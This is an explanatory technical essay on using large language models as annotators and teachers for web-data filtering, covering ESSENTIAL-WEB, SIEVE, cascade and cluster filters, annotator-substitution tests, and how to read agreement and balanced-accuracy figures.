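Other projects replaced people with stronger models. To choose a teacher for *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0*, Essential AI had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet label 2,017 random pages and 871 pages on science and technology, and treated their labels as gold. It then measured how well three candidates agreed with them. On the random pages, average kappa with the two gold models was:

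| Category | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad subject, such as science | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Narrower subject, such as mathematics | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Narrowest subject, such as algebra | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Education level | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Technical correctness | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Mean of all 12 categories | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

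Essential AI chose Qwen2.5-32B because it ran much faster than DeepSeek-V3 and scored only 0.06 lower. Qwen2.5-14B scored 0.53, which was too low to use.

Technical correctness scored lowest of all the categories, which is not apparent from the mean. The measure is lenient, since each model could give up to two labels per category and one label in common counted as agreement. Even so, on the science pages, Qwen2.5-32B and the gold models agreed about technical correctness 77% of the time, when chance alone would give 55%. Essential AI's filters for mathematics and medicine both rely on this category. A curator who uses those filters can trust the subject labels much more than the correctness labels.

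Essential AI also tested its decision to do without human labels. Six people labelled 1,150 documents in four of the twelve categories, with three people labelling each half. Average kappa ranged from 0.38 to 0.54 between two people, and from 0.48 to 0.74 between a person and either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3. It was 0.81 between the two models. Each of the six people agreed more with the models than with the other people.

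A good model would agree with careless people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two people each judge 80% of pages correctly and make their mistakes independently. They agree on 68% of pages, because they are both right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. A model that is always right agrees with each of them on 80%.

But a model with a consistent error could produce it too. If the model always gets the same 5% of pages wrong, it still agrees with each person on 77%, which is more than they agree with each other. A second model that makes the same errors would agree with the first on every page. Comparing models therefore can't reveal errors they share, but experts who know the subject can. People labelled four categories, but not technical correctness, where experts would have been most useful.

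The main arguments for using models as gold annotators are cost and consistency. GPT-5.2's verdicts on the video descriptions cost Mohammed and colleagues $2.52, which would pay a person for 19 minutes at $8 an hour. Models don't get tired after a few hundred pages, and they can apply an 8,000-word rubric that few people would keep in mind. They're also useful for ruling out candidates, since a curator hardly needs an expert to reject one that disagrees with two strong models about half the time, as small models sometimes do. High agreement is harder to interpret, because it could come from shared skill or shared mistakes.

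Idahl and colleagues relied on a model in the same way for propella-1. Gemini-3-Pro labelled their 3,000 test documents, and several leading models supplied the training labels. They acknowledge that the models may share biases that high agreement would hide, and that models used as evaluators tend to favour text like their own. They had no human labels to compare with, and they had not yet tested whether filtering with the annotations produces better language models. People did have to label a few of the training documents, because some commercial models' content filters blocked them. A curator of material on crime, drugs or sexual health might have the same problem.

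### When a model may stand in for a person

A teacher's accuracy against a majority vote doesn't show whether the teacher is good enough, because the people who voted would not score 100% either. Calderon, Reichart and Dror proposed a direct comparison in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025). It needs at least three people who label the same 50 to 100 items, and works as follows:

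1. Set one person aside. On each page, compare this person's verdict, and then the model's, with the verdicts of the remaining people.
2. Give the model a point if it matches the others at least as well as the person does, and give the person a point if the reverse holds. On a tie, both get a point.
3. Work out the share of pages on which each scored. The model beats the person if a statistical test shows that its share, plus a small allowance, is higher than the person's.
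4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The model passes if it beats at least half of them.

The allowance reflects how much cheaper the model is than human annotators. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 when the people are crowd workers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, which makes the test easiest to pass where labels cost most. They accept any well-justified value, though, and a curator who hired doctors because medical errors are dangerous may want a smaller allowance. If there is only one trusted expert, the curator can recruit less qualified people and test whether the model matches the expert's labels more closely than they do.

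When the subject is rare, a useless model can pass the test. Suppose three people agree on all of 100 random pages, only one of which qualifies. A model that rejects every page does worse than each person on just that one page. The gap of 0.01 is far below the smallest suggested allowance, so the model passes. Calderon and colleagues describe adjustments for skewed labels. Adding likely positives to the sample also solves the problem, because the model would then do worse on many more pages.

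Having the same people label every item is often impractical, and *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. The test repeatedly draws a random set of items, takes three human labels for each, and replaces one with the model's label. It then compares agreement among the three human labels with agreement in the mixed set, using Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance agreement. The model passes if the replacement raises disagreement by less than 10% in at least 95% of the draws. For example, if alpha is 0.60 for the human labels, disagreement is 0.40, and alpha for the mixed set has to stay above 0.56.

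Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations. With each model's best prompt, they passed in 47.3%, though some of that gain may be luck, because each model had up to five attempts. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

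The results depended as much on the task as on the model. Every text model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset called Loneliness, where people agreed with each other at 0.90 and the best mixed panel reached only 0.61. A curator therefore can't assume that a model that passes on one criterion will pass on another.

Independent correct labels for one of the image datasets made it possible to check the test. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. When a model passed, about 100 items were often enough.

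A pass means the model is about as good as a typical panel member, so the test is easier to pass when the panel is weak. In simulations, a model that labelled at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Neither test can detect a mistake that the people and the model both make.

Mohammed and colleagues made similar swaps on their panel of four people, where average agreement was 0.59. Replacing any person with any of the four models lowered it. Qwen3.6-36B, an open model that ran on a single Apple computer, lowered it by 0.04 to 0.11, depending on which person it replaced. GPT-5.2 lowered it by 0.23 to 0.30 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.27 to 0.33. Picking the best-known model would therefore have given lower agreement with the panel than testing the models and picking Qwen, which is free.

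### Pages with more than one defensible verdict

Even careful people will disagree sometimes, because the criterion doesn't settle every case. The contract for renting hives to almond growers, from the beekeeping example, could reasonably pass or fail. If labellers have to choose, one may keep it and another may drop it, even if both think either answer is acceptable. The gold label then depends on how people break ties, and the teacher is marked wrong if it breaks them differently.

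Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, suggest asking people to mark every answer they consider reasonable. They tested this with five commercial models that rated whether online comments were toxic. The model that ranked best when people had to give one answer per comment, as is usual, performed 34% worse than the model they selected after allowing for several reasonable answers. Forcing a single answer can therefore lead to choosing the wrong teacher, as well as misjudging how good a teacher is.

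A curator could let labellers mark each page "keep", "drop" or "either". If most people mark a page "either", neither decision by the teacher counts as an error, and the errors that remain are worth fixing. A large share of "either" is also a sign that the prompt needs another rule. The curator still has to decide what to do with these pages. Guerdan and colleagues treat this as a policy decision, and set a threshold for the share of people who must find an answer reasonable before it counts.

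### Correcting estimates with a small human sample

Even a teacher with known faults can help to estimate how common a subject is. Prediction-powered inference combines a large number of model labels with a small number of human ones. The model's labels give a first estimate, and the human sample shows how far off it is:

corrected estimate = model's rate on the large sample + (human rate − model's rate) on the small sample

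Suppose the teacher accepts 4.0% of 100,000 random pages. People label 1,000 of these pages and accept 50, while the teacher accepts 42 of the same 1,000. The teacher's rate is 0.8 percentage points too low on this sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 pages is 4.8%.

Combining the teacher's labels with the human labels can reduce the margin of error. The 1,000 human labels alone would give an estimate of 5.0%, with a margin of about 1.4 points. If the teacher and the people disagree on 20 of the 1,000 pages, the corrected estimate has a margin of about 0.9 points. Matching that with human labels alone would take well over 2,000 pages. If the two disagreed on more than about 48 of the 1,000 pages, the human labels alone would give a narrower margin than the corrected estimate.

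The correction changes only the estimate, so a curator who learns that the true share is 4.8% still doesn't know which pages the teacher mislabelled. It also assumes that the one human answer it uses for each item is correct. Guerdan and colleagues point out that forced choices on ambiguous items can therefore mislead this method too.

Human labels are also needed to work out a filter's accuracy from its agreement with a reference model. In *CascadeFilter*, He, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built a filter that sends easy documents to a small model and hard ones to a large reference model, such as GPT-5.5. It has a statistical guarantee on how often its answers match the reference model's. They subtract the share of documents on which the reference model is wrong to get a lower bound on the filter's accuracy. If the filter matches the reference model on 95% of documents and the reference model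 is wrong on 3%, at least 92% of the filter's answers are correct. Like any figure for plain accuracy, this lower bound is of little use when the subject is rare, so the curator needs to measure the reference model's errors on qualifying pages and on other pages separately, using the gold sample.

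## Training a small classifier to copy the teacher

A teacher that passes these checks is still too expensive to run on every page. Filtering OpenWebText's 13.5 million snippets with GPT-4o alone costs about $67,000. SIEVE, a system by Zhang and colleagues, cut this to between $110 and $800 per filter.

### What the filters cost

Zhang and colleagues put SIEVE's cost at less than 1% of GPT-4o's. That holds for four of their five filters:

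| Filter | Ratio of rarer to commoner verdict | GPT-4o verdicts | Cost of verdicts | Cost of student | Total | Share of $67,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.026 | 6,000 | $30 | $80 | $110 | 0.2% |
| Climate | 0.043 | 7,500 | $40 | $80 | $120 | 0.2% |
| Politics | 0.153 | 60,000 | $300 | $170 | $470 | 0.7% |
| Quality | 0.457 | 60,000 | $300 | $170 | $470 | 0.7% |
| Mainstream knowledge | 0.208 | 100,000 | $500 | $300 | $800 | 1.2% |

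AI had the cheapest filter even though it was the rarest subject. Pages about AI probably share a vocabulary that a student can learn from a few thousand examples. The mainstream filter copies GPT-4o's guesses about how many people know something, and no particular set of words predicts those guesses.

The totals appear to leave out the cost of checking. The ratios in the table come from 5,000 random snippets. Judging that many with GPT-4o costs about $25, almost as much as all the training labels for the AI filter. A gold sample from human labellers would add to the cost.

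Running the student makes up more of the total cost on a larger corpus, because that cost grows with the corpus while the number of labels needn't grow much. Running the climate student over OpenWebText cost $50. Running it over Essential AI's 23.6 billion documents would cost about $87,000, compared with $40 for its labels, so at that scale a faster student saves far more than a cleverer choice of labels.

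### Choosing which snippets to label

A student learns little from another thousand pages that obviously have nothing to do with the climate. SIEVE therefore uses *active learning*, in which the current student's scores determine which snippets the teacher labels next. The procedure is:

1. Shuffle the corpus and have GPT-4o judge a first batch, which is therefore random.
2. Train the student on these verdicts. It gives each snippet a score from 0 to 1, and a higher score means that a PASS is more likely.
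3. Score the next snippets in the shuffled order. Send a snippet to GPT-4o only if its score falls inside a search interval, which starts as the full range from 0 to 1.
4. After 2, 4, 8, 16 snippets and so on, estimate the score that best separates passes from fails, and narrow the interval around it.
5. Once GPT-4o has judged another full batch, retrain the student on all verdicts so far, reset the interval and repeat from step 3 until the labelling budget runs out.
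6. Run the final student over the whole corpus.

The student is the encoder of T5-large, an older Google language model, with one added layer that produces the score. It has fewer than 770 million parameters. Training gives less weight to snippets that the student already classifies easily.

Step 4 depends on a definition of the best separating score. If *f*(*x*ⱼ) is the student's score for snippet *j*, and *p*ⱼ is the probability that GPT-4o would pass it, then:

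threshold = the score *s* that minimises [ Σ *p*ⱼ over snippets with *f*(*x*ⱼ) ≤ *s* ] + [ Σ (1 − *p*ⱼ) over snippets with *f*(*x*ⱼ) > *s* ]

The left-hand sum is the expected number of passes at or below the threshold, and the right-hand sum is the expected number of fails above it, so their total is the expected number of mistakes. Suppose GPT-4o fails snippets with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7, and passes those with 0.8 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 misclassifies two snippets, while a threshold of 0.7 misclassifies none. The formula uses probabilities because GPT-4o sometimes changes its verdict when it judges the same snippet again. These probabilities are unknown, so SIEVE estimates the threshold from the verdicts it has collected.

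The usual form of active learning, *uncertainty sampling*, selects snippets with scores near 0.5 for labelling. About half of these would pass if the student's scores were accurate probabilities, but they aren't accurate when the student has seen very few passes. At the ratios in the table, 1,000 random snippets include about 25 passes for AI and 41 for climate. A student trained on so few may give scores near 0.5 to many snippets, almost all of which fail.

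Suppose 2,000 snippets score close to 0.5 and 5% of them would pass, while 600 score close to 0.9 and half would pass. If GPT-4o judges 500 snippets from each group, it will find about 25 passes in the first and 250 in the second. Zhang and colleagues prove that labels from a narrow interval around the best threshold approach an even split between passes and fails, provided the chance of a pass changes gradually with the score. If even the highest-scoring snippets mostly fail, the algorithm queries those.

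### How many labels this saves

In the appendix to Zhang and colleagues' paper, SIEVE needed three to four times fewer queries than random sampling to reach about the same agreement with GPT-4o. It took 7,500 queries rather than 25,000 for climate, 6,000 rather than 25,000 for AI, and 25,000 rather than 100,000 for politics. The rest of the paper reports this reduction inconsistently. The introduction claims more than six times fewer queries, and the results section claims "more than three and six times fewer". The caption of the accompanying figure gives more than five times for politics and more than three for climate, although the figure shows accuracy for climate and AI. Compared with uncertainty sampling, SIEVE needed two to three times fewer queries.

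The saving in money is smaller, because training and running the student costs about the same either way. SIEVE reduced the total from $195 to $120 for climate and from $195 to $110 for AI. For politics, the total fell from $570 to $205, but the $205 student was slightly less accurate than the $470 one in the table.

SIEVE saves money only because it scores snippets as they arrive. Many active-learning methods score the entire corpus before choosing each batch. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this would have added about $750 to the cost for climate and $1,800 for politics. For climate, active learning would then have cost far more than labelling 25,000 random snippets.

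Evidence from other projects is mixed. *LLM on a Budget* (2025) tested a different way of favouring uncertain documents on five kinds of student, from simple statistical classifiers to a small neural language model. Students trained on the labelled documents this method chose were substantially more accurate than those trained on randomly chosen ones.

Correcting for rare classes doesn't always help, though. In *Active Learning with Foundation Model Priors*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared several methods on text datasets with uneven classes, including DIRECT, an earlier method that inspired SIEVE's. On unseen texts, DIRECT did worse than plain confidence sampling, a form of uncertainty sampling, in nine of ten comparisons, and worse than random sampling in eight. The tests didn't include SIEVE's own algorithm, and they allowed labels for 10% or 20% of the texts, whereas SIEVE used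 less than 1%. Still, a method designed for rare classes may not beat random labelling on a new subject, and a small trial of both costs little.

### Kinds of page that active learning can miss

A student can also have high overall accuracy and still miss part of what it was meant to learn. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) looked for hate speech against religious groups in a collection where it made up 1.34% of the comments. They started each student with 100 labelled comments, including 50 hateful ones that were all aimed at Muslims. They then used active learning to look for hate speech against seven other groups, including Jews, Christians and Hindus.

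With uncertainty sampling, the final student recognised only 2% of the test comments aimed at groups other than Muslims. Random sampling did better, possibly because a student trained only on hate speech against Muslims gives low scores to other hate speech, so uncertainty sampling may never select it for labelling.

Discriminative active learning found the most of them, at 55%. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled documents from unlabelled ones, then requests labels for the documents that look least like the labelled set. Its F1 was not significantly different from the highest F1 of any method, so a curator who looked only at F1 would have had little reason to prefer it. However, precision stayed below 20% with every method, and on an easier task with news articles almost every method found the missing group.

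Silcock and Löwe deliberately biased their starting set to imitate a keyword search. SIEVE starts from a random batch, which avoids that bias but may contain very few passes. At the AI filter's pass rate, 500 random snippets would include about 13 passes. If a beekeeping curator's first 13 passes are all about mites and honey, the student may give a low score to a page on the law of keeping bees. SIEVE would then rarely request labels for such pages, because it concentrates on scores near the threshold. The search interval reopens at the start of each round, so a few other snippets get labels, but probably too few to find a rare kind of page. Reserving part of every batch for random pages, or for pages unlike those already labelled, would reduce this risk.

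### Labelling on a large scale

Essential AI used a large training set instead of a carefully selected one. Its teacher, Qwen2.5-32B, labelled 104.6 million documents, and the company trained a 0.5-billion-parameter student on an 82-billion-token sample of them. *ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* reports that training on 12 billion tokens gave similar agreement with the gold models. That is roughly 12 million documents of average length, so the company could have trained a student almost as good with far fewer labels.

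The recipe was mainly designed for speed. The teacher read a long prompt and wrote an average of 791 tokens per document. Before training the student, Essential AI used a program to extract the labels from these answers and rewrite them in a condensed format of about 51 tokens. It also removed the prompt, so the student learned to go straight from a document to its labels. The company measured what each change contributed:

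| Model | Prompt | Output | Documents per second per GPU | Speed relative to teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B teacher | full | full | 1.4 | 1 |
| 0.5B | full | full | 5.1 | 3.6 |
| 0.5B | none | full | 5.5 | 3.9 |
| 0.5B | full | condensed | 50.9 | 36 |
| 0.5B, as used | none | condensed | 70.3 | 50 |
| 0.5B | none | no generated text | 189.2 | 135 |

A model 64 times smaller was only 3.6 times faster while it still wrote long answers, because language models generate text one token at a time. Shortening the answers made it a further ten times faster. In the last row, an added layer would predict the labels directly, as in SIEVE's student, but Essential AI left that for future work.

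Labelling all 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 GPU-hours, or a week on 512 AMD processors. At the teacher's speed, it would have taken about 4.7 million GPU-hours. Extrapolating from OpenWebText, SIEVE's climate student would need roughly 44,000 GPU-hours for the same corpus, but it would apply only one criterion. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different processors, but it suggests that fixed labels in 12 categories take less computing than separate students once a curator has three or more criteria, as long as those criteria can be defined using the labels.

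### Judging clusters of similar pages

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's scores to keep or drop whole clusters of text instead of training a student. The method turns each chunk of text into an embedding, groups similar chunks into clusters, and merges these into larger clusters to form a tree. Starting at the top of the tree, it has Gemini 2.5 Flash score 100 random chunks from a cluster. It keeps the whole cluster if the average score is high enough, drops it if the average is low enough, and otherwise repeats the test on the smaller clusters inside. This works to the extent that similar texts deserve similar scores, and scores did vary less within the smaller clusters.

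The tree method sent fewer than 10% of chunks to the large model. That could still be a very large number, because one of the corpora contained 5.85 billion documents. The FineWeb-Edu student needed only 460,000 labelled pages, including those for testing. Language models trained on the tree method's selection matched or beat those trained on the FineWeb-Edu student's selection, but Busa-Fekete and colleagues call the comparison inconclusive because the two methods used different teachers.

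For a rare subject, the published settings would fail at the first step. With the FineWeb-Edu prompt, the method drops any cluster that averages below 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. If 1% of pages qualify under a yes-or-no criterion, the whole corpus averages 0.01, and the method would discard all of it. Lowering the limit wouldn't solve this, because a random sample of 100 pages has a 37% chance of containing no qualifying page. The curator would have to start from much smaller clusters, which takes more calls to the large model.

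Even then, the verdict applies to a whole cluster. Shop pages for beehives are probably very similar, so rejecting their cluster could also discard the few that give useful advice on choosing a hive.

### Sending doubtful pages to the large model

CascadeFilter, by He and colleagues, is a *cascade* with three stages. A ready-made model with 4 billion parameters first reads only the passages most relevant to the question. If its confidence is too low, it reads the whole document. If its confidence is still too low, the filter uses the answer of a large model, GPT-5.5. The confidence score also depends on whether the small model gave similar documents the same answer.

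Over 13 tasks, the small model classified an average of 57.6% of documents from the passages and 27.8% from the full text. The remaining 14.6% went to GPT-5.5, ranging from 2.5% to 31.2% across tasks. He et al. choose both confidence thresholds together because the passage threshold affects which documents reach the full-text stage. When they set the thresholds separately, the estimated cost was 2.65 times as high, though they warn that their cost figures are unaudited.

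The small model receives the criterion as a question, so a new criterion requires no training. GPT-5.5 only has to label a sample of 119 to 3,618 documents to set the thresholds. But running the cascade on a web corpus is expensive. Sending 14.6% of OpenWebText's snippets to GPT-5.5 would take almost 2 million calls, and the input alone would cost about $10,000 at $5 per million tokens. A cascade is therefore better suited to a collection that a cheaper filter has already reduced.

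The cascade's statistical guarantee covers only overall agreement with GPT-5.5, which is a poor measure of performance when the subject is rare. On one task with few positive cases, the cascade was right about 91% of the time, but its F1 averaged over the two possible answers was only 0.59. Agreement with GPT-5.5 also fell below the 90% target in 6 of 20 runs on this task, although the guarantee allows this in at most 5% of runs. He et al. have not yet explained the discrepancy.

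A curator could combine the approaches by training a student and having the teacher judge only the snippets that the student classifies with the least confidence. For OpenWebText, using GPT-4o to judge the 1% of snippets with the lowest confidence would cost about $675.

### What the student doesn't learn

GPT-4o reasons through each SIEVE prompt before it answers, but the student is given only the snippet and the final PASS or FAIL. Essential AI's student isn't given a prompt either, so both learn the curator's rules only from examples. For instance, the beekeeping prompt excludes reports on pesticide bans that contain no advice for beekeepers. If the training sample includes only two such reports, the student may keep all reports like them because they mention bees and colonies. Labelling more of these reports might fix this, but rewording the rule won't.

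The curator also loses explanations, such as the sentence the teacher quotes in response to the beekeeping prompt, if the student outputs only a score. Sending the page back to the teacher produces an explanation of the teacher's judgement, which may have nothing to do with why the student scored the page wrongly.

Zhang and colleagues suggest training a student on GPT-4's written reasoning as well as its verdicts. A student that wrote out its reasoning for every page would probably lose most of its speed advantage, since Essential AI's student ran about 13 times faster with condensed answers than with full ones.

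Changing the prompt has no effect on a student that has already been trained. If the beekeeping curator decides to include histories of beekeeping, they have to repeat the labelling, training and filtering. That is affordable with SIEVE on a corpus the size of OpenWebText, but adding a thirteenth category to Essential AI's corpus would require another pass over 23.6 billion documents. Storing an embedding of each document during the first pass would reduce the computation needed for later changes, because a new classifier could use the embeddings without reading the text again. Essential AI lists reusable embeddings as a benefit of its design in the last row of its speed comparison.

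The teacher can relabel the old training sample under the new prompt, but that works better if the sample is random. SIEVE picks most of its snippets for being close to the old boundary, so they may include hardly any histories of beekeeping. A random sample contains histories in proportion to their share of the corpus, whatever the old criterion was. It also gives an estimate of how common the subject is. Getting that estimate from SIEVE's snippets would require knowing each one's chance of selection, because they include far more borderline cases than the corpus does.

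## Measuring how well the classifier agrees with the teacher

A curator can check a trained student by having it and the teacher judge the same new pages and counting how often they agree. Zhang and colleagues did this for all five SIEVE filters on random snippets from OpenWebText. They treated one GPT-4o verdict per snippet as correct and used these verdicts to score the student, GPT-3.5-Turbo (an older and cheaper OpenAI model) and a second GPT-4o call with the same prompt. The scores are balanced accuracies, so a filter that guesses at random or keeps everything would get 50%.

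| Filter | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4o, second call | SIEVE's student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate | 88.9% | 96.6% | 96.7% |
| AI | 58.2% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| Politics | 84.1% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| Mainstream knowledge | 76.1% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Quality | 74.5% | 88.2% | 86.3% |

The student agreed with GPT-4o more often than GPT-3.5-Turbo did on every filter. It also cost at most $800, whereas one pass of GPT-3.5-Turbo over the corpus would have cost $13,000. But the student was trained on thousands of GPT-4o's labels. If GPT-4o tends to reject company news, for example, the student can learn to do the same even though the prompt doesn't call for it. A low score for GPT-3.5-Turbo therefore shows that its labels differed from GPT-4o's, not necessarily that they were worse. However, its score of 58.2% on the AI filter is so close to guessing that it probably did apply that prompt badly.

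The type of student made little difference. Zhang and colleagues also tried DeBERTa, another small pretrained model, which came within 0.3 points of GPT-4o's second call after 9,000 labels on both climate and AI. The T5 model they used did so after 7,500 labels for climate and 6,000 for AI.

### What 96.7% means when 4% of pages qualify

GPT-4o passed about 4.1% of random snippets for climate, or 4,120 in every 100,000. Suppose the student agrees with GPT-4o on 96.7% of the snippets it passed and 96.7% of the 95,880 it failed. The student then keeps 3,984 snippets that GPT-4o passed and 3,164 that it failed. Kappa is 0.69, but precision against GPT-4o is only 56%, because GPT-4o failed so many more snippets than it passed that even a 3.3% error rate on them lets through a large number.

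Other pairs of rates have the same average:

| Correct on passes | Correct on fails | Passes kept | Fails kept | Precision | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96.7% | 96.7% | 3,984 | 3,164 | 56% | 0.69 |
| 94.4% | 99.0% | 3,889 | 959 | 80% | 0.86 |
| 99.0% | 94.4% | 4,079 | 5,369 | 43% | 0.58 |

A balanced accuracy of 96.7% is compatible with any precision from 39% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues report only this average of the true positive and true negative rates, so the precision of their climate filter is unknown. Someone who trains a model on the filtered text can't tell whether GPT-4o would have rejected a fifth of it or more than half.

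The same calculation for the other filters, again assuming equal rates on both verdicts, changes their ranking:

| Filter | Share with the rarer verdict | Balanced accuracy | Precision on the rarer verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.5% | 95.7% | 37% | 0.51 |
| Climate | 4.1% | 96.7% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Politics | 13.3% | 95.6% | 77% | 0.83 |
| Mainstream knowledge | 17.2% | 91.0% | 68% | 0.72 |
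| Quality | 31.4% | 86.3% | 74% | 0.70 |

The AI student has a much higher balanced accuracy than the quality student. With equal rates, though, almost two thirds of its dataset would be snippets that GPT-4o had rejected, and its kappa would be the lowest of the five.

Balanced accuracy can also mislead a curator who uses it to choose between versions of a student. It gives all the passes together the same weight as all the fails together, so with climate each missed pass lowers the score as much as 23 wrongly kept fails. A student therefore scores highest by keeping any snippet with more than a 4.1% chance of passing, and the version with the highest balanced accuracy will tend to be lenient. Zhang and colleagues used separate validation data to pick the best version of each student, but don't specify which measure they used.

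### How often GPT-4o agrees with itself

The second GPT-4o call shows how stable the labels are. The label sometimes changed between calls even though both used a temperature of 0, at which the model should always pick the most likely next token and so repeat its answer exactly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the changes to small variations in how the hardware computes.

Inconsistency in the teacher's labels limits what a test can show about a student. Suppose GPT-4o passes a particular snippet nine times out of ten. A student that always passes it matches GPT-4o's usual verdict but will still disagree with one test label in ten. If the student scores 86.3% on quality, part of the remaining 13.7% comes from labels like these, so a better student might not score noticeably higher.

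A student can still agree with GPT-4o more often than GPT-4o agrees with itself. On that snippet, a second call matches the first only 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while the student matches it 90% of the time. In general, if two calls disagree on a share *d* of snippets, the best possible student would disagree with a single call on between *d*/2 and *d* of them. SIEVE's student scored slightly higher than the second call on climate and AI, but those leads of 0.1 and 0.2 points could also be luck. Zhang and colleagues don't give the number of test snippets, but even 5,000 would include only about 200 climate passes, and the margin of error on the balanced accuracy would be more than a point.

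A matching score doesn't mean that the student makes as few errors as the second call. Two identical calls should pass the same number of snippets on average, so changes from pass to fail should be about as common as changes from fail to pass. If *π* is the share of snippets that pass, this is enough to work out how many verdicts change:

share of verdicts that change = 4 × *π* × (1 − *π*) × (1 − balanced accuracy)

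For the climate filter, two GPT-4o calls would disagree on 4 × 0.041 × 0.959 × 0.034, or about 0.5%, of snippets. The second call repeats roughly 93% of the first call's passes and 99.7% of its fails, so its precision is about 93%. A student that matched 96.7% of GPT-4o's passes and 96.7% of its fails would disagree with GPT-4o on 3.3% of snippets, six times as many. Its precision would be only 56%, even though its balanced accuracy would be slightly higher than the second call's. Zhang and colleagues conclude that SIEVE matches GPT-4o's accuracy, but for the climate filter that holds only if the student's errors are split between passes and fails in much the same way as GPT-4o's.

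For quality, the formula gives a rate of about 10%, meaning that GPT-4o's judgement changed on about that share of snippets. This may be partly because the quality prompt has no rule for combining the qualities it lists.

A curator can reduce the noise by having the teacher judge each test page several times and using the majority verdict. If GPT-4o passes a snippet 90% of the time, the majority of five calls will be a pass 99% of the time. At GPT-4o's price, making five calls per snippet raises the cost of judging 5,000 test snippets from $25 to $125. Pages with split votes are also worth reading, because they may reveal a gap in the prompt. Majority voting doesn't correct errors that the teacher makes consistently, such as accepting every biography of a mathematician.

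### Asking people to settle the disagreements

The student scored slightly lower than GPT-4o's second call on mainstream knowledge and quality. To test whether the student was really worse or GPT-4o was biased towards its own decisions, Zhang and colleagues took 100 random snippets for each filter on which the student and GPT-4o disagreed, and had groups of 13 people judge them. The majority sided with the student on 54 of the mainstream snippets and 53 of the quality snippets.

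With 100 snippets per filter, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the student's true share could be from 44% to 64% for mainstream and from 43% to 63% for quality. Pooling the two filters gives 107 out of 200, with a margin of 7 points, and an even split is still within that margin. Telling 54% apart from 50% would take about 600 snippets. The data therefore don't establish the "slight edge" that Zhang and colleagues describe for the student.

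The test does support the weaker claim that the student is not much less accurate than GPT-4o at judging quality. Where the two agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy comes from the snippets they disagree on, which are roughly 14% of the total for quality. Even if annotators would side with the student on only 43% of all such snippets, its overall accuracy by their standard would be about 2 points lower than GPT-4o's, a small loss for most purposes.

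The accuracy of the student and the teacher is unknown, because nobody judged the snippets on which they agreed. The student's accuracy on quality would be about 89% if people had overturned 5% of those shared verdicts, but about 72% if they had overturned 25%. The result on the disagreements would be 53 out of 100 in both cases.

We'd also see an even split if the majority vote were close to random. GPT-4o itself probably judges many of these snippets inconsistently, and people may have found them just as hard. Zhang and colleagues don't report how closely the annotators agreed, and a vote of seven to six counted as much as a unanimous one.

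The test also combines disagreements over snippets the student kept with disagreements over snippets it dropped, and these matter differently to a curator. In principle, the student could have been right on 44 of 50 dropped snippets and only 10 of 50 kept ones. The total would still be 54, but most of the disputed snippets in the dataset would be bad.

Finally, no one voted on the three topic filters. Human judgements would have been most useful there, since documents on which the classifier and GPT-4o disagree could make up 44% of the climate dataset and 63% of the AI dataset.

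### A good average with a failed category

*ESSENTIAL-WEB V1.0* gives separate scores for each of its 12 categories, so readers can see where its student does badly. Essential AI scored the student against the two gold models it had used to choose the teacher. On 2,017 random documents, the average kappa was 0.74 for the teacher and 0.71 for the student. Before training, the same small model had scored 0.00. The categories behind these averages changed much more than the averages did:

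| Category | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Broad subject | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Narrower subject | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Document type, broad scheme | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Document type, detailed scheme | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Education level | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Reasoning depth | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Technical correctness | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| Missing content | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Extraction artifacts | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Mean of all 12 categories | 0.74 | 0.71 |

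The student's subject labels matched the teacher's almost perfectly. It did badly on extraction artifacts, the category for damage from converting a web page to plain text, such as leftover code and broken formulas. Someone building a mathematics dataset might well want to drop pages with broken formulas, and this student's labels would be a poor way to find them. Gains of 0.20 in two other categories offset much of this loss in the mean.

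These scores also don't directly measure how well the student copies the teacher, because Essential AI compared both with the gold models, not with each other. Two models can both agree with a gold model on 80% of documents and still disagree with each other on up to 40%, if their mistakes are on different documents.

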